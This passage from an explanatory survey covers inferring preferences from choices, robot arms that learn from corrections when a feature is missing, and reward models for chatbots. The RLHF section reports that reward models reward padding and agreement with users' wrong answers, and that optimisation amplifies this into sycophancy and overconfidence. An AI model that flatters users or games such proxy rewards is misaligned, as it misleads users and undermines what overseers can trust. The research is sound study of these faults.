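The judges' answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the joint observer's inferences and 0.76 with the reward-only observer's. Each correlation is based on only four points, one for each kind of walker, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the lower one runs from −0.75 to 0.99. We therefore can't conclude from these correlations that the joint observer is closer to human judgement. The hardest case is more informative, because the two observers' inferences differed there and most people's answers agreed with the joint observer's.

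### When the list of construals is long

The joint observer had to consider only two construals, one with all the notches and one with none. If a city had ten unlocked buildings and Alice might know about any combination of them, the observer would have to consider 1,024. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that their hard-coded list of construals would be far too simple for real settings, where nobody knows in advance which features a person might be missing.

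Banerjee and colleagues tried a larger problem, but simplified it by assuming they already knew the reward. They simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and ice, and estimated from each driver's routes which of these the driver tended to ignore. They recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but not the bias about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that drivers nearly always pay attention to parked cars, whatever their bias, so their routes are weak evidence of that bias. The method also worked for 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, with about twelve minutes of driving from each. The researchers have not yet tested it on human drivers.

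They also asked whether a reward-only observer could explain a driver who ignores ice by supposing that she likes it. In one grid, such a driver crossed two icy patches about equally often. A simulated driver following the best-fitting reward model, which included a bonus for driving on ice between cones, mostly crossed one of them and sometimes missed the goal, so a simple taste for ice can't reproduce her behaviour. A separate reward for every action in every square could match her behaviour much more closely, but we would learn nothing from it about what she wants, as with the rewards that merely restated Zurcher's choices.

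When both the reward and the construal are unknown, many combinations of the two can fit the same behaviour. Rane and colleagues warn against assuming that people who don't apply for financial support are uninterested, since they may not know that they are eligible. But an official could also wrongly assume that everyone who doesn't apply is unaware of the support, when some of them don't want it. The official could distinguish the two groups by telling them about the support and seeing who then applies.

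### Preferences of people who are still learning

Alice may also find out about the unlocked buildings on her own, or discover only after a few visits that she likes the bakery. Her early choices are then weaker evidence of her preferences than her later ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from the choices of such a learner. The learner sees the reward of each choice she makes, while the observer sees only the choices.

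They first assume that the learner has no regret in the long run. If $a^*$ is the best option and $a_t$ is her choice at time $t$, this means that

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[R(a^*) - R(a_t)\big] \le f(T)$$

where $f(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$, so her average loss per choice shrinks to nothing. An assistant can then do almost as well as she does by always recommending whatever she chose last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss is at most $1 + f(T)$.

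However, the assistant can't necessarily learn how much she likes the other options. Someone who orders the same coffee every day has no regret whether she likes only that coffee or likes everything on the menu equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a more general form of this example to prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rewards of a no-regret learner.

The observer can learn more if the learner keeps making noisy choices. In their second model, she follows the logit rule using her current estimates of the rewards, which gradually approach the true ones. The observer takes the logarithm of how often she has chosen each option, as in the example with two trains. Suppose she picks two cafés equally often for 20 days while she finds out what she likes, then picks her favourite 73% of the time, which corresponds to a true utility difference of 1. The observer estimates the difference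 at 0.77 after 100 days and 0.97 after 1,000 days, because the first 20 days become a smaller share of the record.

The theorems for both models assume an idealised learner who eventually finds out what she is missing, and Alice may not be one. If she never tries the door, she will still be going to the fast-food restaurant after 1,000 days, and her choices won't have become more informative to the observer.

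## A robot arm that lacks a feature its user cares about

A household robot's user may care about something that is missing from the robot's list of features. This is the reverse of Alice's case, in which her observer knew about an unlocked building that she had never noticed.

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table and passes too close to the woman sitting there. She pushes the arm away, which happens to lower it a little. The robot describes its paths only by their distance from the table, so it infers that she wants the cup closer to the table. It moves lower for the rest of the task but stays as close to her as before.

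Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, start from this example. Robots that learn from physical corrections usually plan by minimising a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The cost of a path $\xi$ is $\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)$, where $\Phi(\xi)$ adds up the features along the path and $\theta$ contains their weights. After a push, the robot works out the path $\xi_H$ that the push would lead to, compares it with its current path $\xi_R$, and changes the weights:

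$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

If the push lowers the total distance from the table by 5 units and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weight on that distance rises by 0.5. The rule cannot account for a push made for some other reason. Tracking uncertainty about the weights would not solve this, because the robot would still consider only weights on the features it has.

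### Would she have pushed it that way?

Someone who wants the cup lower will usually push it down. If she pushes it mostly sideways, she is spending a lot of effort on a small change in height, so height is probably not what she wanted to change. Bobu and colleagues turned this into a measure of how well the robot's features explain a push:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\big(\lVert u_H \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\big)}$$

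Here $u_H$ is her push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, and $k$ is the number of directions in which she can push.

Suppose she can push in two directions, and she pushes with a force of 4 sideways and 1 downwards. The squared size of her push is 17. A downward push of 1 would have lowered the cup just as much, and its squared size is 1, so $\hat\beta$ is $2/(2 \times (17 - 1))$, or about 0.06. If she had pushed with a force of 1 sideways and 4 downwards, $\hat\beta$ would be $2/(2 \times (17 - 16))$, or 1.

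To find out what values to expect, the researchers had 12 people push a robot arm with seven joints while it carried a cup. They told the participants whether to correct the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person or its tilt. They calculated $\hat\beta$ for robots with different lists of features. It was significantly higher when the list included the feature the participant was correcting ($p = 0.0017$). Pushes meant to correct a missing feature still changed the listed features appreciably, so a robot that learned from every push would infer preferences that people hadn't meant to express.

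The robot uses these data to convert $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that its features explain the push. It then multiplies the step in the update rule by

$$w = \frac{p\,e^{-\theta' \cdot \Delta\Phi}}{p\,e^{-\theta' \cdot \Delta\Phi} + (1-p)\,G(\Delta\Phi)}$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the change in the features and $G$ is a bell curve around zero, which describes changes that happen by accident. If $w$ is 0.1, the weight on distance from the table rises by 0.05 instead of 0.5.

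Twelve more people then corrected the arm in four tasks, with the arm learning under both the old rule and the new one. The arm carried the cup too high in two tasks and held it at the wrong angle in the other two. For each problem, the arm had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The new rule kept the arm's path significantly closer to the one participants were trying to teach when the feature was missing ($p = 0.001$), and the two rules did equally well when it was present.

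Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new rule, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better or did the task more as they wanted. That makes sense, because the rule only keeps the robot from learning something wrong, and the robot still doesn't know that the woman wants more space.

### Demonstrations that no weights can explain

The same idea works when a person guides the arm along a whole path. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had the robot infer $\beta$ together with the weights, using the Boltzmann model $P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta \cdot \Phi(\xi)}$. A larger $\beta$ means less noise, and when $\beta$ is 0, every path is equally likely whatever the weights are. As with the train travellers, behaviour alone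 can't separate the size of the weights from the noise, so they considered only sets of weights with a fixed overall size.

Suppose the robot considers two explanations, that the woman wants the cup close to the table or that she wants it away from a laptop. She guides the arm on a detour around her body. Compared with the only other path, the detour costs 1 unit more if she cares about the table and 2 units more if she cares about the laptop. A robot that fixes $\beta$ at 3 gives the detour a probability of 5% under the first explanation and 0.2% under the second. Both explanations fit the detour poorly, but the robot ends up 95% sure that she wants the cup close to the table because the laptop explanation fits even worse. If the robot also considers a $\beta$ of 0, it ends up 95% sure that $\beta$ is 0 and only 52% sure that she wants the cup close to the table.

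A robot that finds a low $\beta$ under every explanation can stop and ask for clarification, or it can ignore the input and carry on. (The study of corrections in the 2020 paper is the same one as in 2018, so the evidence for the new update rule comes from 12 people and not 24.)

The researchers tested the method on demonstrations from 12 people, with a robot whose features were efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When they asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature the robot lacked, it had low confidence in every set of weights.

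The method did less well when participants started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided their bodies also stayed well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred from one of these, with high confidence, that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. Laptop distance was a proxy for body distance, much as price was for unmeasured quality in the car data. The robot can detect a missing feature only if none of its other features explains the behaviour nearly as well. With more features, some combination is more likely to fit any single demonstration, so Bobu and colleagues expect that robots with richer models will need much more input to detect a missing feature.

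The robot can also have a feature but define it differently from the way people do. The researchers measured closeness to the table by adding up the cup's distance from it at every point on the path. By that measure, the best path drops straight to the table and then stays just above it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the robot interpreted their demonstrations as careless. After a single demonstration, several sets of weights were still plausible, but the robot found the right weights when it combined all 12.

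### Tracing the missing feature

A robot that detects it lacks a feature can ask the user to teach it the feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced a method for this called a feature trace. To teach the robot about distance from her body, the woman moves the arm until the cup is right next to her, then guides it steadily away. The robot assumes that the feature's value starts near 1 and falls throughout the movement to near 0. If she can't easily reach either extreme, she can set the start and end values herself.

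Every pair of positions on a trace is then a comparison, so a trace with 100 positions gives 4,950 comparisons, although most of them follow from the others. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the robot learns the feature from these comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model. This model is the logit rule for two options, and here the value of the feature, $\phi(s)$, takes the place of utility. The robot fits $\phi$ to several traces, adds it to its list of features and goes back to the push that started the process. It still needs the push because a trace shows how a feature changes but not how much the user cares about it.

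Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, extended the method to robots that learn from demonstrations. The user first teaches each feature separately and then demonstrates the whole task. They report that learning features this way can reduce the data the robot needs and help the inferred reward carry over to new situations.

Traces have two weaknesses. First, they show which positions have higher feature values but not how much higher. Suppose one version of the feature falls linearly from 1 at her body to 0 one metre away, and another is the square of the first. Both fall over the whole distance, so both fit the trace. But moving the cup from 20 to 50 centimetres away lowers the first by 0.30 and the second by 0.39, while moving it from 50 to 80 centimetres lowers them by 0.30 and 0.21. A robot with the second version would try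 harder to avoid coming very close, but less hard to add distance beyond that.

The other weakness is that several things can change at once along a trace. If the woman always moves the cup from her body towards the window, the robot might learn closeness to the window instead. She can prevent this by starting from different sides, but she has to realise that the starting side matters. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* suggests that the robot could propose useful starting positions itself, which would reduce the user's work.

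### Asking which paths are alike

To give a trace, the user has to know which feature is missing. She probably knows if she has just pushed the arm for a particular reason, but she may not if she finds its movements unpleasant without knowing why. SIRL (similarity-based implicit representation learning), a method from 2023, gives her an easier task. She looks at three paths and says which two are most alike. A neural network learns an embedding from the answers, as the economists' algorithm did with breakfast cereals, and the robot uses the embedding as its features when it infers a reward.

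Suppose path A is high and far from the woman, B is low and far from her, and C is high and close to her. A robot whose only feature is height treats A and C as identical. If she says A and B are the most alike, no weight on height can explain her answer, so the robot needs a feature that separates C from A.

One answer picks one pair out of three, so it contains at most 1.6 bits, whereas a single trace orders a hundred positions. Each similarity question therefore takes the user less effort, but the robot may have to ask many more of them. The answers also do not show whether she wants the cup close to her or far away. According to the survey, researchers have used this kind of feedback to learn representations for reward learning, and the robot then needs other evidence to infer the reward.

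The robot does not have to end up with exactly the same features as its user. Write $\phi_H(s)$ for her features in state $s$ and $\phi_R(s)$ for the robot's. If some matrix $F$ gives $\phi_H(s) = F\phi_R(s)$ in every state, then for any weights $w$ she might have,

$$w \cdot \phi_H(s) = (F^T w) \cdot \phi_R(s)$$

so the robot can represent her reward exactly. It loses nothing by measuring in inches if she thinks in centimetres. It could also satisfy this condition by recording everything it can measure, but then it would have to infer a weight for each measurement from a handful of pushes. The questions are worth asking because they reduce the number of weights to something a user can teach.

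### Features the demonstrator neglected

A robot can have every relevant feature and still learn nothing about one of them if the person didn't pay attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or had too much else to think about.

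They model this by giving each feature its own level of attention $\beta_i$:

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\xi)\Big)$$

The demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. If this product is close to zero, either the user ignored the feature or the feature does not matter to her, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not show which.

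The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and asks about them. It calculates the variance of each feature and compares it with the variances produced by simulated people who either attended to that feature or ignored it. It then picks the set of neglected features that best fits the observed variances. The number of possible sets doubles with each added feature, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight, so the researchers had a language model (GPT-5.2) remove features that few people would care about, such as distance from a fork. Finally, the robot names a feature it is unsure about, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it assumes the person attended to the named feature only in the new ones.

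In simulations with one neglected feature, this method recovered the reward better than asking about features at random. An experiment in which 12 participants guided an arm then tested whether explanations help real people. The robot gave no guidance in one condition, first showed the path it currently rated best in another, and named the neglected feature in the third. It always named the correct feature, so the experiment did not test whether the robot can detect which feature a real person is neglecting.

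The reward improved by 0.021 with explanations, where 1 is the full range of rewards among the test paths. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when participants only saw the robot's path. But the robot used the special weighting of new demonstrations only in the explanation condition, and without that weighting the reward fell by 0.017 there too. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant, so the gain came largely from the weighting. Merker and colleagues reasonably reply that the weighting is justified only if the robot has told people what to focus on, but with 12 participants it remains unclear how much the explanations improved the demonstrations themselves.

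Participants who had only seen the robot's path often misidentified the problem, while most of those given an explanation said they had emphasised the feature it named. But some of them took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible, so the two groups taught the robot different things.

The explanations didn't make teaching feel easier. Participants rated their workload about the same in all three conditions, and each demonstration took about 15 to 17 seconds. Five people preferred explanations, five preferred seeing the robot's path and two preferred no guidance. A better question might still save effort by reducing the number of demonstrations a robot needs, but this study couldn't test that because everyone gave the same number.

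### When the wrong features do little harm

Simulations in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) suggest that some errors in the features hardly matter. In a simulated building with eight zones, an operator sets the insulation and airflow, and a heating controller responds according to a reward that the operator doesn't know. The operator infers this reward from the controller's behaviour to predict its response to the next change. The method discards combinations of features that hardly vary in that behaviour. The table shows the operator's return, where numbers closer to zero are better.

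| How the operator models the controller | Operator's return |
|---|---|
| Correct features | −129.6 |
| Two redundant features added | −131.8 |
| Five redundant features added | −130.9 |
| Wrong weights on three rarely exercised features | −129.9 |
| Interactions between temperatures left out | −128.4 to −129.5 |
| Ignores how the controller will respond | −153.2 |

These scores measure how well the operator performed, which does not always match how accurately it inferred the reward. An operator that was given the true reward scored no better than about −154, because the calculation became unstable. Fixing the three most important weights at their true values also lowered the return, to −141.4. The results come from one task with no people in it, and from a method designed to suppress rarely exercised features.

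Still, some of them probably hold elsewhere, because only differences between options affect a choice. A wrong weight on the tilt of the cup does no harm as long as every path keeps the cup upright, but it matters once someone asks the robot to pour. Similarly, a redundant feature should get a weight near zero if it varies independently of the features that matter. If it always changes along with one of them, the robot can't infer which of the two the person cares about.

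A missing feature is most dangerous when another feature can explain the same choices. Suppose the woman and her laptop are both on the left of the table, and she guides the cup around to the right. The robot infers that she wants to protect the laptop. As long as nobody moves the laptop, the robot does exactly what she wants. If she moves it to the right, the robot will carry hot coffee past her on the left every time, whereas a robot that had learned nothing might do so only half the time. More demonstrations with the laptop on the left would make the robot more confident in its mistake. One demonstration with the laptop on the right could reveal the mistake. She would still guide the cup to the right, and avoiding the laptop would no longer explain why.

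## Ratings of chatbot answers and what reward models learn from them

To train chatbots on people's ratings, companies show raters two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a large neural network to predict which one they will choose. The companies don't start with a short list of features, as the robot arm's designers did.

Engineers call this network a reward model. It is usually a language model with its last step replaced. It converts a question $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long list of numbers $h(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y)$. The Bradley–Terry model predicts which of two answers a rater picks from their rewards. It is the same logit rule for two options that the robot arm used to learn from feature traces. Unlike in the car study, training adjusts $h$ as well as $w$, so the network learns its features from the ratings.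 The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How length earns a reward

Suppose raters care only about correctness and pick a correct answer over a wrong one 88% of the time, which makes correctness worth 2 units. Each comparison has one correct and one wrong answer, and the correct one is longer 80% of the time because it explains more. The longer answer then wins $0.8 \times 0.88 + 0.2 \times 0.12$, or 73%, of the comparisons. A reward model that can measure length but not correctness gives the longer answer an extra $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1 unit, although the raters put no weight on length.

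A model that recognised correct answers perfectly would give length a weight of zero. Real models are somewhere in between. Suppose the network also has a clue that points to the correct answer 70% of the time, whichever answer is longer. The best-fitting weights are then 0.92 for length and 0.51 for the clue, so when the two disagree, the longer answer gets the higher reward. Length is a proxy for correctness here, as price was for quality in the car data.

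That prediction is right for these ratings, because the longer answer is correct 63% of the time when the two disagree, but it stops being right once the chatbot learns to pad its wrong answers.

### What reward models have been found to reward

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent. For many school maths problems, they compared a wrong answer with a correct one, and then with a padded version of the correct one. Padding lengthened the correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477. The older model, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance on the unpadded pairs but usually rewarded the padded correct answer more than the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised padding, sometimes enough to reward a short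 wrong answer more than the padded correct one.

Adding a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think") to correct answers also lowered the models' accuracy, by 22.6% on average.

They also tested whether the models reward agreement with the user. They took questions for which a model gave the correct answer the highest reward, then added a suggestion from the user. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model favoured the suggested answer.

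| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |

The ideal figures would be 0 and 100. DeBERTa favoured the suggestion about 60% of the time whether it was right or wrong.

Some of this probably comes from the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites evidence that raters tend to choose answers that match the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness. (Itai Shapira is not the Shapira who compared base and aligned models.) In comparisons of medical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were systematically longer, and that higher Bradley–Terry scores were associated with worse scores on safety-critical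 criteria.

Language models used as judges also tend to rank longer answers higher. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the judges' rankings for one set of medical questions, and up to 3 places for another. These are only associations, and the longer answers may have been better in some respects.

Researchers can measure many such features by counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. But to find out whether a feature itself changes the reward, researchers have to vary it on its own. For example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) rewrites answers to make them vaguer or less technical. This is like setting car prices by coin toss, as long as the rewriting changes nothing else.

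Public sites that rank chatbots have to deal with length as well. AlpacaEval publishes a length-controlled win rate, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two answers, can adjust its rankings for length and formatting. In its simplest form, such an adjustment adds the difference in length to the logit model:

$$\ln \frac{P_A}{P_B} = s_A - s_B + \gamma(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of an answer, and the site ranks the chatbots by $s$ alone. If A beats B 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.41. If A's extra length accounts for 0.30 of that, A's adjusted win rate is 53%.

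The adjustment can also remove credit that A deserves, for instance if its answers are longer because they include a step that B leaves out. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress that features like length carry some information about quality. They also note that neither site reports whether a chatbot with a better score has changed in other unwanted ways, such as becoming overconfident.

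### When raters want different things

So far we have assumed that all raters have the same preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when their preferences differ. It uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the ratings but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds the rater's state at the time of rating.

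Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with hidden context, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, or Borda count, as it did with the descriptions of Paris. To see why, suppose raters compare every pair of answers equally often, and let $P(a \succ b)$ be the share who pick $a$ over $b$. The rewards that fit best then satisfy, for every answer $a$,

$$\sum_b P(a \succ b) = \sum_b \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

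The left side is $a$'s total wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so an answer with more wins always has a higher reward.

Suppose five students rate three answers to a question about applying to university. Three of the students need financial aid and two don't. Each student always picks the answer with the higher utility for them.

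| Answer | Utility if they need aid | Utility if they don't | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains grants | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| Gives essay tips | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| Gives the same tips badly | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

The grants answer has by far the highest average utility, and it beats each of the others 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit still puts the essay tips first, with a reward 0.31 higher, because they win every comparison with the badly written version. Without that version, the grants answer would come first by 0.41. Voting theorists know this as a weakness of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

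Raters can also gain by lying. If the three students who need aid claimed to prefer the badly written tips to the good ones, the good tips would win only 40% of their comparisons, and the grants answer would come first.

In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants. The chatbot therefore learns to leave grants out, although a minority needs the information badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. For example, if the three students valued the answers at 0.1, 0.01 and 0 instead of 10, 1 and 0, they would make the same choices, but the essay tips would now have the highest average utility. The Bradley–Terry fit gets the order right if the hidden differences in utility are independent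 across answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each.

Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single reward. In one version, answer $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma_a$ suggests that something hidden affects how people value the answer.

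They tried this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model's input did not include which criterion applied. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness ratings and 77% for the harmlessness ratings, but only 53% for the two combined. The method thus detected that the ratings depended on a hidden criterion.

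They also tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one for 25% of these prompts. A second version of their method lowered this to 13% when they scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

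However, scoring by a low percentile penalises any answer that people disagree about. That is sensible if they disagree about whether an answer is dangerous, but it would also penalise the grants answer, which is worth 10 to some students and nothing to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that designers themselves review the answers with high variance, which seems a safer use of the method.

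### How optimisation amplifies an error

A reward model that is slightly wrong about typical answers can be very wrong about the answers a chatbot gives after training on it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), splits the reward into a true and a spurious part:

$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is the probability that an answer is acceptable, $s$ is a feature that raters happened to reward, and $\alpha$ measures how well the reward matches what matters. RLHF reweights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, as in the formula for aligned language models, so the spurious part of the reward multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{(1-\alpha)s/\beta}$. When optimisation is strong (small $\beta$), this factor can become enormous for a rare answer with a very high $s$.

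In his example, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and a chatbot has three possible answers. Their acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their spurious scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, which gives rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Applying the formula at several strengths shows what happens as optimisation gets stronger:

| $\beta$ | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
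| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

The chatbot improves at first because answer 1 correctly gets a higher reward than answer 2. Then it comes to give mostly answer 3, the worst, because that answer's reward is slightly higher still. Checking the reward model on the original chatbot's answers would hardly have revealed the problem, because answer 3 is so rare among them that the reward has a correlation of 0.88 with acceptability.

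Agreement with the user can grow in the same way. Suppose a chatbot endorses a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and these answers earn 0.5 more reward than the others. Training raises the share to 29% if $\beta$ is 1 and to 65% if $\beta$ is 0.25. Shapira and colleagues proved that, for a given question, the share rises exactly when endorsing the belief covaries positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the original chatbot's answers.

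To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a correct one. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then sampled several answers from a chatbot and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, agreement became more common on the questions where it had the higher average reward and less common on the others, so optimisation also makes answers more truthful where the reward model scores corrections higher.

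They propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to keep agreement at its original level, and show that this changes the trained chatbot as little as possible. They have not tested the correction. Using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement and someone who knows which of the users' beliefs are false.

Penalising one feature can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length. With the heaviest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (short pieces of text), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The researchers think the pressure moved from length to confidence, because hedging takes up space and reward models tend to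 penalise it. Overconfidence may not fully explain the lower accuracy, because shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that worked from one that moved the bias to another feature. Researchers therefore have to examine the answers the chatbot gives after training, and measure features other than the one they corrected. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to show that its correction worked.

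### Giving the features names

If developers knew what a reward model's features meant, they could spot a spurious one before training a chatbot. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward from the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given text. GPT-4o labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. For example, one feature responds to calculation and programming, and another to privacy and respect. *SparseRM* (2025) uses such features to judge whether statements are true, and finds one for "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another for jokes and pranks.

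A feature can have a readable label even if raters didn't use it. If raters prefer long answers, a feature labelled "ethical considerations" could get its weight because answers that discuss ethics tend to be long. Labelled features are easier to inspect than raw network activity, but they are human-aligned only if they predict what people choose when only that feature of the answer changes.

Fein and colleagues removed named features instead. They averaged the network's internal numbers over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction $p$ of length 1. Then they subtracted the part of each answer's representation that lies along it:

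$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

They built this direction from maths problems and tested it on a general benchmark of answers. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07, so the correction also worked on new kinds of question. But for open-ended prompts, they built a new direction from similar prompts. They could not remove the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

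Removing the length direction did not make the reward models more accurate overall. Average accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, while accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8% when the researchers used the models to pick the best of 64 answers to maths problems. The readable rules for kidney allocation hardly improved predictions of real people's choices either. The argument for named features therefore depends more on their use in finding and fixing particular faults than on better generalisation.

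### Do large networks make chosen features unnecessary?

Many machine-learning researchers would reply that nobody needs to choose features, because a large enough network already represents everything people care about. The length example partly supports this, since a network that recognises correct answers need not reward length. So does the comparison between the two Skywork-Qwen models, which were trained in the same way. The model with 8 billion parameters favoured a user's wrong answer 24% of the time, compared with 43% for the model with 0.6 billion.

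But AllenAI's model also has 8 billion parameters, and its figure was 58%, so training data and method matter as well as size. In the experiments of Fein and colleagues, the networks represented length and hedging well enough for the researchers to find a direction for each, but the ratings gave these features the wrong weight. This suggests that the errors often don't come from a missing representation.

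A larger network doesn't help when the ratings favour the wrong answer, or when raters differ in ways the text doesn't reveal. In the example with the five students, each answer's reward could already take any value, so a larger network would add no flexibility, but the fit still ranked the essay tips first.
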